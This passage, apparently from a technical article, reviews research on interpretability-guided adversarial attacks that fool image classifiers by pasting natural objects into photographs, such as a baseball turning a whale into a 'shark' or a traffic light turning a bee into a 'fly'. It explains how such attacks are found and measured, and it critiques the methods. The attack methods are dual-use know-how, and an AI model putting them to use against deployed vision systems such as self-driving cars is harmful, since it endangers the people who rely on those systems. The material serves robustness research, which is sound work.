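Here h(k) is the activation of unit k at the sampled position, and g(c,k) is the gradient, the rate at which the logit of class c rises as h(k) rises. For example, if raising an activation by 0.1 raises the logit for "fireboat" by 0.02, the gradient is 0.2. An activation of 6 then adds 1.2 to the attribution. The atlas averages the attributions of the vectors in each cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average.

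In the last layer before average pooling, the gradient is the weight between the unit and the class divided by the number of positions, so the attribution is exact. In earlier layers, the logit does not depend linearly on the activations. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, so multiplying it by the whole activation gives only an estimate.

An atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, its layout depends on the projection settings, and the averaging can hide detail. Carter and colleagues point out that it is little help in thinking about new combinations of activations. A whale with a baseball is such a combination, so researchers could get the idea for the attack from the atlas but could not see its result there.

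### Three pastes and a larger test

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that contribute strongly to them. They plotted the difference between each activation's attributions to the two classes horizontally and grouped similar activations vertically. Content near either edge favours one class, and content in the middle supports both about equally. Each of three comparisons between similar classes showed something odd on one side.

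| Source class → target class | Content on the target's side | Other class this content supports |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel → scuba diver | a round, shiny, metallic object | steam locomotive |
| Grey whale → great white shark | something like the red stitching on a baseball | baseball |
| Frying pan → wok | noodles | carbonara |

The metallic object was plausibly an air tank, which a scuba diver carries and a snorkeller does not. But its activations supported "steam locomotive" even more strongly, so InceptionV1 seemed to use the same detector for both. Pasting a similar-looking object into a photograph of a snorkeller moved the label towards "scuba diver". The second comparison suggested that one detector responds both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Enlarging the pasted baseball changed the label again, from "great white shark" to "baseball".

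The noodles probably work differently. Noodles don't look like a wok, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Pasting in noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other pastes lowered the scores for their source classes. The noodles' position in the atlas, closer to the middle of the comparison, had hinted at this weaker effect. Evidence that distance from the middle consistently predicts how well a paste works would support the method, but three examples are too few to tell.

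Because one successful photograph is weak evidence, Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about 2 out of 5 photographs. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each photograph raised the rate to about 1 in 2.

This increase is surprisingly small. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed in 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of photographs, even if the patch size were fixed. The actual rate of about 50% suggests that success depends mostly on the photograph, and that a patch that fails in one corner usually fails in the others too, as one would expect from a network that averages over positions. The photographs also came from the training set, so InceptionV1 had already been trained to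 label them correctly.

Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the attack did more than cover up the original subject. This is a good control for covering, but it doesn't show that the particular object matters. Testing that would also require pasting in photographs of unrelated objects.

"Activation Atlas" reports that optimized adversarial patches are "far more effective" than these attacks and work much more reliably. Many comparisons between classes suggest no attack, some of the content that looks promising in an atlas has no effect, and the researchers tested only one network. They expected a different approach to be better for finding such patches systematically. The attacks interested them because a person had designed them from an understanding of the network.

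### Why a small baseball gives "shark" and a large one "baseball"

A toy model of average pooling can explain the effect of size. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from InceptionV1. Suppose that a region showing the whale contributes 8 points to "grey whale", 7 to "great white shark" and 0 to "baseball". A region showing the baseball contributes 0, 4 and 14 points, where the 4 points for "shark" come from the stitching. If the baseball covers a share p of the picture, averaging the two regions gives these logits:

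- whale = 8(1 − p)
- shark = 7(1 − p) + 4p = 7 − 3p
- baseball = 14p

| Share covered by the baseball | Whale | Shark | Baseball | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | grey whale |
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | grey whale |
| 0.30 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 | great white shark |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | baseball |

"Shark" overtakes "whale" when 7 − 3p exceeds 8 − 8p, which happens above p = 0.20. "Baseball" overtakes "shark" when 14p exceeds 7 − 3p, which happens above p = 7/17, or about 0.41. Between these two sizes, the label is "great white shark".

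The logit for "shark" falls as the baseball grows, but it takes the lead because the logit for "whale" falls faster. Covering the image therefore contributes to the error but can't produce it alone. A noise patch that contributed nothing to any class would give 8(1 − p) for "whale" and 7(1 − p) for "shark", so "whale" would stay ahead at every size.

The model may also explain why all three attacks used pairs of similar classes. If the whale region contributed only 3 points to "shark", "shark" would need p = 0.56 to overtake "whale", but "baseball" would have overtaken both long before that. The label would go straight from "grey whale" to "baseball", which would hardly count as an error. Similarly, if the stitching contributed only 1 point to "shark" instead of 4, no size of baseball would produce the label "shark".

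### Logical formulas for single units

A person using an atlas has to recognise stitching or noodles in an odd-looking picture. Mu and Andreas automated this step. Their program describes each unit with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It extends an earlier method called Network Dissection, which labels each unit with a single word.

The program needs photographs in which people have marked what every pixel shows. Mu and Andreas used ADE20k, a collection of scenes with 1,105 labelled concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and whole scenes. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each unit, they enlarged its activation map to the size of the photograph and marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5% over the whole collection. A formula marks pixels too, namely those whose labels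 make it true. The program then scores the match by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels that both mark) / (pixels that at least one of them marks)

For example, suppose that a unit marks 1,000 pixels and "water" marks 3,000, with 500 in common. The IoU is 500 / 3,500 = 0.14. If adding "AND NOT blue" removes 2,000 of the water pixels, only 100 of which are shared, the IoU rises to 400 / 1,600 = 0.25, so the longer formula describes the unit better.

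Three ways of joining concepts give about 12 billion formulas of length three alone, which is too many to test, so the program uses a beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length of ten. Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length three reached 0.12, and one of length ten reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

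Averaged over all units, the IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of length ten, a 68% improvement but still a poor match. If a unit and its formula marked equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each area overlapped the other. The scores are low partly because a unit marks only 0.5% of all pixels. If a unit responded only to water, and water covered 5% of the pixels, the IoU could not exceed 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the formula is wrong, or that the unit responds strongly to only some examples or parts of what the formula names.

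### The igloo in the corridor

Mu and Andreas used the weights between units and classes to design attacks. The attacker chooses a target class, lists the units with the largest weights to it, and reads their formulas to find something that should not support the class. The attacker then pastes it into a photograph of another scene.

One of the main units for "clean room", a dust-free room for laboratory work or manufacturing, also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's label from "corridor" to "clean room", although the same picture did not have this effect on every other network tested. In two other attacks, pasting a cradle into a street produced the label "fire escape", and pasting laundry machines into a forest path produced "viaduct".

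The formula behind the cradle attack was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, but ADE20k has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them. A person still has to look at pictures of the objects to work out what they share. The attack would presumably work better with a cradle whose rails are easy to see.

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. If the picture was too small, the original label usually remained. At larger sizes, the igloo quite reliably caused the intended error, but the cradle often did not. The laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

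The arithmetic of the last layer explains why size matters. Suppose "clean room" scores 2 points below "corridor", and the unit's weight to "clean room" is 0.5 higher than its weight to "corridor". If nothing else changes, the unit's mean activation has to rise by 4 to close the gap. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is a total rise of 196, or about 16 at each of 12 positions. An igloo that covered half as many positions would close only half of the gap. An igloo also changes the activations of many of the other 511 units, and the calculation for one unit leaves out these side effects. The recipe therefore produces good candidates for attacks, but each one still needs to be tested.

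Mu and Andreas started each attack from one photograph they chose by hand, and they report no success rate over many corridors. The atlas attacks, by contrast, used 1,000 photographs per class. Changing the igloo's size and position shows that its success did not depend on one lucky placement, but this corridor may have been unusually likely to be mistaken for a clean room once an igloo was pasted in.

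### Descriptions in ordinary words

A formula can only contain concepts that somebody has labelled. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction with MILAN, a program that describes units in ordinary English. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the most active regions, and searches for a phrase that fits them.

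The obvious choice would be the phrase that a person is most likely to use for the regions, but people often choose vague phrases that fit many units. MILAN therefore looks for a phrase that is much more likely for this unit than for units in general. The criterion is called pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here d is the description, E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit. This criterion alone favours clumsy phrases because it penalizes common words such as "the", so MILAN multiplies the second term by 0.2 and chooses among 50 candidates that already have a high p(d | E).

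Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person would describe a unit's regions as "animals" with probability 0.02 and as "animals and vehicles" with probability 0.01. For units in general, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0001.

| Description | log p(d \| E) | pmi | Score with the factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | −3.91 | 0.00 | −3.13 |
| "animals and vehicles" | −4.61 | 4.61 | −2.76 |

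MILAN picks "animals and vehicles", whereas a program that chose the most likely phrase would pick "animals" and miss the vehicles. The fuller description is more useful to someone planning an attack.

Both probabilities come from neural networks that Hernandez and colleagues trained on 60,000 human descriptions, collected from three people for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Because a network generates MILAN's descriptions, they can contain that network's mistakes. For instance, MILAN described one unit as "noodle dishes", while a person saw yellow and green animals, food, instruments and other objects.

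Hernandez and colleagues looked for possible attacks by searching a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for units whose descriptions contained words with very different meanings. One such unit, in the last layer before the output, responded to animals and vehicles and had large weights to "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They pasted an object from a photograph with animals or vehicles into each of three validation photographs without any. Each time, the network gave a label that they considered unrelated to the pasted object. For example, it chose "amphibian" when the object was a military vehicle.

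This example is weaker than it looks because Hernandez and colleagues treat "amphibian" as an animal, but the full name of the ImageNet class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". ImageNet has separate classes for several frogs and salamanders, so an animal class called "amphibian" would break the rule that no class contains another. A military vehicle looks a lot like an amphibious vehicle, so this attack fails the surprise condition for the same reason as the African elephants that produced the label "Indian elephant". The unit's weights to "hermit crab" and "jeep" do connect an animal with a vehicle, and a pasted jeep that produced the label "hermit crab" would be surprising. But with one photograph per attack and no control patch, the three attacks illustrate the idea and do little to confirm it.

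Other tests cast doubt on MILAN's descriptions in general. Hernandez and colleagues found that MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions better than Mu and Andreas's formulas did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.01 to 0.03 on a measure of text similarity. But Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that such comparisons only show whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most, which may not be typical of what the unit does.

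In their own test, which is closer to an attack, they give the description to an image generator and measure the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. A score of 0.5 is chance. For output units, whose meaning is known because each stands for a class, the correct class name scored 0.98 or more. MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks. For units in the last layer before the output of an ImageNet ResNet-18, the kind used in the vehicle attack, MILAN scored 0.61 and two rival methods each scored 0.93.

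Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this to abstract descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw well. Such descriptions are also of little use to an attacker, who needs the name of something to paste. The result is an average over 50 randomly chosen units per network, so some descriptions may still be accurate.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

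*CoSy* did not test the formulas of Mu and Andreas, but several later papers examine them. The first problem is that the formulas cover only part of a unit's behaviour. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured this for formulas of length three on a ResNet-18. Only 15% of the area where a unit was most active lay inside the region its formula described. In 53% of the photographs that contained something matching the formula, the unit reached its highest range of activation somewhere in the matching region. If an attacker picks a matching photograph at random, there is therefore only about an even chance that the matching content strongly activates the unit, even before anything is cut out of the photograph.

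They also hid everything in the photographs except the content named in the formula and compared the unit's activations before and after. The cosine similarity averaged 0.57, where 1 would mean the same pattern of activation. So the unit responds partly to the named content and partly to its surroundings, which aren't copied when an object is pasted into another image.

La Rosa and colleagues then divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each. In the lowest range, 93% of trained units got an uninformative formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", but in the highest range none did. Untrained networks, whose activations mean nothing, got similarly uninformative formulas in every range. This result is encouraging for attacks based on Mu and Andreas's formulas, which used only the highest activations. But those formulas leave out moderate activations, which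 can add up to a large share of a logit after averaging.

Describing all five ranges makes the result harder to use. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes that a unit can then need 15 concepts, which interact in complicated ways. It proposes weighted sums of concepts instead, because activations vary by degree and a logical formula can only be true or false.

A formula also depends on the labels and photographs used in the search. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human labels for ADE20k with labels from a segmentation model, a network that marks objects in a picture. In the highest range of activations, the formulas from the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Many of the differences, such as "videoplayer" in place of "cdplayer", would lead an attacker to paste much the same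 object. Others reflected gaps in the list of concepts. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such entry, so the search returned "trade name". Adding the missing concept gave a formula with a higher IoU.

When La Rosa and Gilpin used photographs from ADE20k to describe the units of a network that classifies birds, some units got labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. They regard these labels as artefacts, since the bird photographs contain no pool tables and the labels don't explain how the network tells birds apart. But such labels may be the most useful ones for designing attacks. Copy/paste attacks exploit weaknesses like a bird classifier's strong response to pool tables, which photographs of birds alone wouldn't reveal.

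Beam search can also miss the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) introduced a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. Beam search had found a different formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in the older AlexNet, and 39% in DenseNet-161. The improvement in IoU was usually slight. For the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

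Two formulas with the same IoU can still predict different effects from a paste. For one unit, the beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the exact search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". A ball pit in a dining room would activate the unit according to the second formula but not the first. La Rosa and Gilpin found no photograph in the collection that showed both, so the data can't show which formula is correct. Pasting a ball pit into a photograph of a dining room would test this directly.

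## From optimized patches to an automatic search for natural images

The formulas of Mu and Andreas describe what supports a class in general, but not what would make a network mistake photographs of one particular class for another. Content that makes a network mistake a bee for a fly may not make it mistake a truck for a fly. Casper and colleagues therefore ran an optimizer on photographs of the source class and used the resulting patches as hints about which natural objects to paste. In their 2021 study, a person interpreted these hints. The follow-up study automated most of that work by searching through more than 200,000 pictures.

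### Optimizing inside an image generator

Optimizing a patch's pixels directly tends to give meaningless patterns, so Casper and colleagues had the optimizer work through an image generator, BigGAN, instead. BigGAN passes its input numbers through a series of blocks of layers. The optimizer changes one block's output activations and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The later layers have learned to produce images that look like photographs, so the change tends to appear as a visible shape, colour or texture, and the result is called a feature-level adversary.

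The optimizer looks for the change δ to the activations that minimizes

average over x, t and l of { L[C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target] + R[A(x, δ, t, l)] }

A makes the attack picture by drawing a patch with the changed activations, applying a distortion t and inserting the patch into a photograph x at location l. C is the classifier. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the target class, so it is 4.6 at 1% confidence and 0 at 100%. R is a penalty on the patch's appearance.

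Training for Brown and colleagues' patches draws the photograph x, the transformation t and the patch's location l at random, so only a patch that works under most conditions gets a low average loss. The attack is universal if x can be any photograph, not only one from the source class.

The penalty has four parts:

R(a) = λ1 × TV(a) + λ2 × Llogistic[D(P(a))] + λ3 × H[C′(P(a))] − λ4 × L[C′(P(a)), target]

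P(a) is the patch alone, enlarged to full image size, and the four λs set how much each part counts.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of minimizing R |
|---|---|---|
| TV | differences between neighbouring pixels | less fine-grained noise |
| Llogistic | how strongly a discriminator D, a network trained to spot generated pictures, judges the patch to be fake | a more realistic patch |
| H | entropy, or how widely a classifier C′ spreads its confidence | a patch that looks like one definite class |
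| −L | minus the loss of C′ for the target class | a patch that doesn't look like the target |

Casper and colleagues call the last three "disguise" terms. The entropy and target terms have to be used together. To see why, suppose there are three classes, the target is "pufferfish", and λ3 and λ4 are both 1.

| Confidence of C′ in crane / pufferfish / other | H | L for pufferfish | H − L |
|---|---|---|---|
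| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.00 | −2.60 |
| 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

Entropy alone would rate a confident prediction of "pufferfish" as highly as a confident prediction of "crane". With both terms, "crane" gets the lowest penalty. Nobody has to choose "crane" in advance, since the optimizer settles on whatever wrong class it can find.

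A patch can look like a crane on its own and still produce the label "pufferfish" once it is in a photograph. One reason may be that the judge C′ need not be the network under attack. Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained networks as judges because these gave patches that were easier to interpret. They also suggest that when the patch shrinks, the crane's fine details fade, while colours and patterning that resemble a pufferfish become more prominent. If so, the attack depends partly on how the network treats small objects, and a person looking at the enlarged patch would miss this.

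They also tried two attacks that aren't square patches. A "region" attack replaces one section of a generated picture's activations, so the new content blends into its surroundings. A "generalized patch" takes the 10% of pixels that a region attack changed most, and can be pasted into any photograph. Square patches generally worked best.

### How well the optimized patches work

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches that covered a sixteenth of the image. They compared seven versions of the method: the full one, five with parts removed, and one that optimized pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done. For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not label as the target class when given the patch alone. They then averaged the network's confidence in the target class for each patch over 100 patched photographs.

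The pixel-optimized patches were the least effective of the seven, even though setting pixels directly gives an optimizer more freedom. The way patches were selected may partly explain this. A patch that works by exaggerating the target's appearance, as the toaster patch seems to, would probably fail the test for disguise and drop out of the comparison. The result therefore applies to patches that don't resemble their target, which are the ones that matter for finding unexpected associations.

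Pieces cut from the centre of target-class photographs gave a mean confidence of only 0.0018, compared with 0.0024 for whole photographs. Since natural pictures of the target have so little effect at this size, the optimized patches must contain something that affects the classifier much more strongly than an ordinary likeness does.

The ten patches chosen for printing were the best of a batch of 100. Their effect fell by less than half when they were printed and photographed. Across the 90 photographs, the classifier's confidence in the target class averaged 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.318, so the patches worked far better in some photographs than in others.

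Some patches also worked on a network they had not been optimized against. Casper and colleagues optimized patches against seven other networks at once, including a vision transformer, and then tested them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean target confidence above 0.1, a hundred times what it would be if confidence were spread evenly across all classes.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

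To find copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues switched off the disguise terms, made several adversaries for one pair of classes and looked for what they had in common. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies all had coloured circles. The researchers hypothesised that "bee features plus colorful balls implies a fly", and tested this by pasting traffic lights into pictures of bees. In the example they show, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

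How much this example proves depends on how they selected it. They allowed themselves ten natural patches for the attack, and out of 50 photographs of bees, they showed the six in which the confidence in "fly" rose most. They would have shown the same six even if the traffic light had worked on no others, a success rate of 12%. The attack shows that the error exists and that a person can find it with few attempts, but not how often it occurs.

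Casper and colleagues also tested whether a simpler method would have suggested the traffic light. They optimized whole pictures, with no bee in them, to maximize the network's output for "fly", and saw little that looked like a traffic light. In another of their attacks, a blue object made the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the pictures optimized for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

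The arithmetic of the last layer may explain why. Suppose that hairy legs add 5 to the logits for both "fly" and "bee", and coloured circles add 2 to "fly" and nothing to "bee". A picture optimized for "fly" alone will be full of hairy legs. But pasting more legs next to a bee leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged, whereas the circles narrow it by 2. An optimizer that works on photographs of bees will find the circles, because its loss depends on how the "fly" logit compares with the "bee" logit.

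The activation atlas inspired this comparison, but the comparison does not test it. Carter and colleagues plotted the difference between each activation's contributions to the two classes, which also cancels out whatever the classes share. With the optimized pictures, viewers have to find the difference between the classes by eye.

### SNAFUE: replacing the person with a search

Going from coloured circles to a traffic light takes some imagination, and a person can only do it for a few pairs of classes. Casper and colleagues automated this step with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), which they presented at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. They assume that a natural picture will have the same effect as a synthetic patch if the network represents the two similarly.

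For each pair of source and target classes, the search takes these steps:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keep the ten that work best. Of the disguise terms, this version keeps only the one that steers a patch away from the target class.
2. Run these ten patches and all the candidate pictures through the network, each on its own, and record their embeddings.
3. Reduce the weight of units whose activation varies a lot among the ten synthetic patches.
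4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every candidate and every synthetic patch. A candidate's score is its highest similarity to any of them.
5. Discard candidates for which the network ranks the target among its ten most likely classes, and keep the 300 with the highest scores.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that increase the confidence in the target most.

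In one run, the source was "photocopier" and the target was "printer", and the search returned pictures of cats. When a cat was pasted over a photocopier, the classifier tended to label the image "printer".

The candidates came from the ImageNet validation set (50,000 images), TinyImageNet (100,000), OpenSurfaces (57,500 images of surfaces and materials) and Broden (37,953), plus four images from a separate experiment. Casper and colleagues give the total as 265,457, although these numbers add up to 245,457. The images need no labels, so anyone can add more.

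A brute-force search would paste every candidate into all 50 photographs, which would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. SNAFUE uses 15,000 runs for the screening and about 61,000 insertions to train the 30 patches. It computes the candidates' embeddings once and reuses them for every pair.

### A worked example

The weight of a unit in step 3 depends on its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its activations over the synthetic patches divided by their mean:

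weight = 1 − standard deviation / mean, or 0 if that would be negative

The reasoning is that a unit equally active for all the successful patches probably has something to do with their success, while a unit active for only some of them is more likely to be incidental.

Take a network with three units and only two synthetic patches, A and B.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
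| Patch B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Patch A, weighted | 4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Patch B, weighted | 4 | 0.88 | 0 |

A candidate with the embedding (8, 1, 0) is closest to patch A. The dot product is 8 × 4 + 1 × 0.29 = 32.29 and the lengths of the two lists are 8.06 and 4.01, so the similarity is 32.29 / (8.06 × 4.01) = 0.999. A candidate with the embedding (1, 5, 2) is closest to patch B, but their similarity is only 0.37. Without the weights, it would have been 0.69, because both have a fairly high value for unit 2.

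Unit 3 does not activate for either patch, but it keeps its full weight, so a candidate that activates it is less similar to the patches. The search therefore ranks pictures higher when they contain little besides the wanted content.

Cosine similarity ignores how strong the activations are, so a candidate with the embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0) would score as high as one with (8, 1, 0). The weaker candidate would have much less effect once pasted, because average pooling adds a patch's activations roughly in proportion to its area. If the patch covers 15% of the picture, the stronger candidate adds about 1.2 to the mean activation of unit 1, and the weaker one adds 0.12. The screening in step 6 has to separate such candidates.

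The method also has a second set of weights, which the example leaves out. These are meant to make successful patches count for more, by multiplying the whole embedding of each synthetic patch by a number from 0 for the least successful to 1 for the most successful. But multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change its cosine similarity to anything. By the formulas given, a patch with a factor of 0.1 has as much influence as one with a factor of 1, and only patches with a factor of 0 drop out.

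Step 5 filters out pictures of the target class, but it uses the network under attack to identify them. If the network ranks "great white shark" eighth for a photograph of a baseball, the filter discards the baseball, even though the search is meant to find such misplaced associations. The filter also keeps a picture of the target class if the network fails to recognize it.

### What SNAFUE found between similar classes

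The follow-up study defines an attack's success rate as the share of patched photographs that the network labels as the target, minus the share it labelled that way before the patch. If the network labels 4 of 50 photocopier photographs "printer" without a patch and 30 with one, the success rate is 60% − 8% = 52%. The subtraction matters for similar classes, where many photographs may be mislabelled even without a patch.

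Casper and colleagues began with the nine successful ImageNet attacks that they knew of, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own 2021 study. They left out the attempts to get traffic lights classified as flies, because those had failed. They also left out the scenes of Mu and Andreas, whose network was trained on Places365. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs. In most cases the patches showed something similar to what a person had found earlier, but the search also found content that nobody had noticed.

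The earlier attacks came from three networks (an InceptionV1, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50), while SNAFUE attacked a ResNet-18, so many of the associations seem to occur in more than one network. For each of the three attacks by Hernandez and colleagues, the search used only the original source photograph, so these replications don't show whether the attack works on other photographs of the same class.

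For a larger test, Casper and colleagues used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and chose as targets the five classes that the network most confused with it, measured by the average confidence the network gave to each wrong class. This made 5,000 pairs, with ten natural patches for each.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 of 50,000 | 6.9% |
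| Pairs whose best natural patch reached 50% | 963 of 5,000 | 19% |
| Pairs in which some natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 of 5,000 | 99.98% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because each pair involves 10 × 50 = 500 combinations of patch and photograph. If every paste had just a 1% chance of producing the target label, independently of the others, at least one would succeed in 99.3% of pairs. A 1% chance is a modest assumption, since these are the pairs that the network confuses most easily. The 19% is more informative. For about one in five of these pairs, the search found an ordinary picture that works on at least half of the source class.

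These rates are probably a little too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the search uses the same photographs to choose its ten best patches and to measure their success. If all 300 candidates really worked 10% of the time, the best ten would appear to work about 20% of the time by luck. But luck could not raise a patch's measured success rate from 10% to 50%, so most of the 3,451 must be quite effective.

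### What the 10.4% control means

The control patches were cut from pictures of the target class and screened at the same ratio as SNAFUE's, with one in 30 kept. Of the control patches, 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's, so the search may appear to have failed to beat its control.

The control is better treated as a benchmark for strong natural patches. A piece of a printer is legitimate evidence for "printer", so we would expect it to change the label. SNAFUE's patches are supposed to contain no printers, yet they succeeded about two thirds as often. Selected pictures of other things can therefore push the network toward a class nearly as effectively as pieces of that class. An attacker who only wanted to change the label would still do better to paste in a piece of the target.

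A different control is missing. One could take 300 random candidates, apply the same filter, paste them into the same photographs and keep the best ten. This would show how much the embeddings contribute beyond the screening alone, and give some idea of the effect of covering part of the photograph.

Another test by Casper and colleagues bears on how much the embeddings contribute. On 100 random pairs of classes, they varied the number of synthetic patches and the number of candidates screened. Screening more candidates gave better natural patches, but any number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 worked about equally well. They attribute the second finding to redundancy, since the optimizer tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Using fewer synthetic patches makes the search faster, because training them takes most of the time, but the redundancy also means that SNAFUE may miss other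 weaknesses of the same pair. However, the result would look much the same if the synthetic patches contributed little and the quality of the natural patches came mostly from the screening.

There is also a simpler rival that uses no synthetic patches. The last layer is linear, so one can compute directly how much a candidate's own embedding favours the target over the source:

preference = logit(target) − logit(source)

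Ranking all the candidates by this number takes almost no time, but it ignores how the pasted picture interacts with the source photograph. The synthetic patches reflect that interaction at least indirectly. If SNAFUE found clearly better patches than this ranking, that would be good evidence that the interaction matters, but Casper and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Clothes and traffic

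All the targets so far were classes the network already tended to confuse with the source. The toy model of average pooling predicts that attacks between unrelated classes should be much harder. Casper and colleagues tested this with ten classes of clothing as sources, including "jean", "apron" and "trenchcoat", and ten classes of traffic objects as targets, including "fire engine", "street sign" and "traffic light".

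They chose these classes with self-driving cars in mind. People in photographs usually wear clothes, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for part of the traffic scenery could kill someone. But the experiment is only loosely related to that danger, because an ImageNet classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a self-driving car has to locate each pedestrian within a scene.

| | Similar classes | Clothing → traffic |
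|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 6.9% | 0.1% (one patch) |
| Pairs with some success on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The single patch that passed 50% is the only class-universal attack between dissimilar classes in the study. By the weaker standard of working on at least one photograph, 540 of the 1,000 patches succeeded. These successes must be concentrated in certain pairs or photographs, for example in photographs of clothing that the network was already unsure about. If every paste had the same chance of success, a rate of 1.5% would be enough to produce 540 successful patches, but practically all of the 100 pairs should then have had a success, and 13 had none.

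The synthetic patches, in contrast, usually worked on more than half of the clothing photographs. A patch of this size can therefore make the network classify clothing as a traffic object, so the natural patches didn't fail because they were too small. Casper and colleagues leave open whether no natural image activates the right units strongly enough, or whether the candidates included such images and the search missed them.

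A brute-force search on a few of these pairs could decide between the two explanations. At 1,000 pictures a second, testing all 13 million pastes for one pair would take less than four hours. If the search found many good patches, that would mean SNAFUE had missed them. If it found none, that would mean natural patches, at least among these candidates, are much weaker than synthetic ones between unrelated classes.

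### How the search fails

Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail to produce an informative attack. They can overlap.

- **The candidates don't include the right content.** If no picture contains coloured circles, the search can't find them. More than half of the candidates come from ImageNet or TinyImageNet, so the search mostly tries the kinds of things that ImageNet contains.
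- **The content is there but the search misses it.** Redundant synthetic patches, the filter for the target class and the limit of 300 candidates could each be responsible.
- **The pictures resemble the target class.** The African elephants that turned hippopotamuses into "Indian elephant" got past the filter in this way.
- **The pictures have nothing visible in common**, as in the attack from "damselfly" to "dragonfly".
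- **The pictures have too much in common.** In the attack from "redbone" to "vizsla", several shared qualities could each have been the cause.

The last three can affect attacks with a high success rate, because the network's answers alone don't reveal them and somebody has to look at the pictures. Casper and colleagues base their estimate of hundreds of easily described weaknesses on their own reading of the pictures, and they don't say how many of the 5,000 sets of pictures had one of these problems.

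They also tried to automate the interpretation of each set of pictures. A captioning network called BLIP described each of the ten pictures in a set, and ChatGPT then summarized the ten captions in one sentence. This worked for a set of cats and a set of children. For a set of black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, which seemed to be the relevant feature. For pictures that all contained parallel bars, ChatGPT found no common theme. Captions name objects, but the classifier often responds to a colour or a pattern, so the captions may have left out the relevant information. A multimodal model of 2026 can process all ten pictures directly and would probably do better.

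*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) republished the ResNet-18 experiments and added a test on a ResNet-50. In that test, SNAFUE was among the more useful tools for helping people find faults planted in the network.

### Newer models and newer searches

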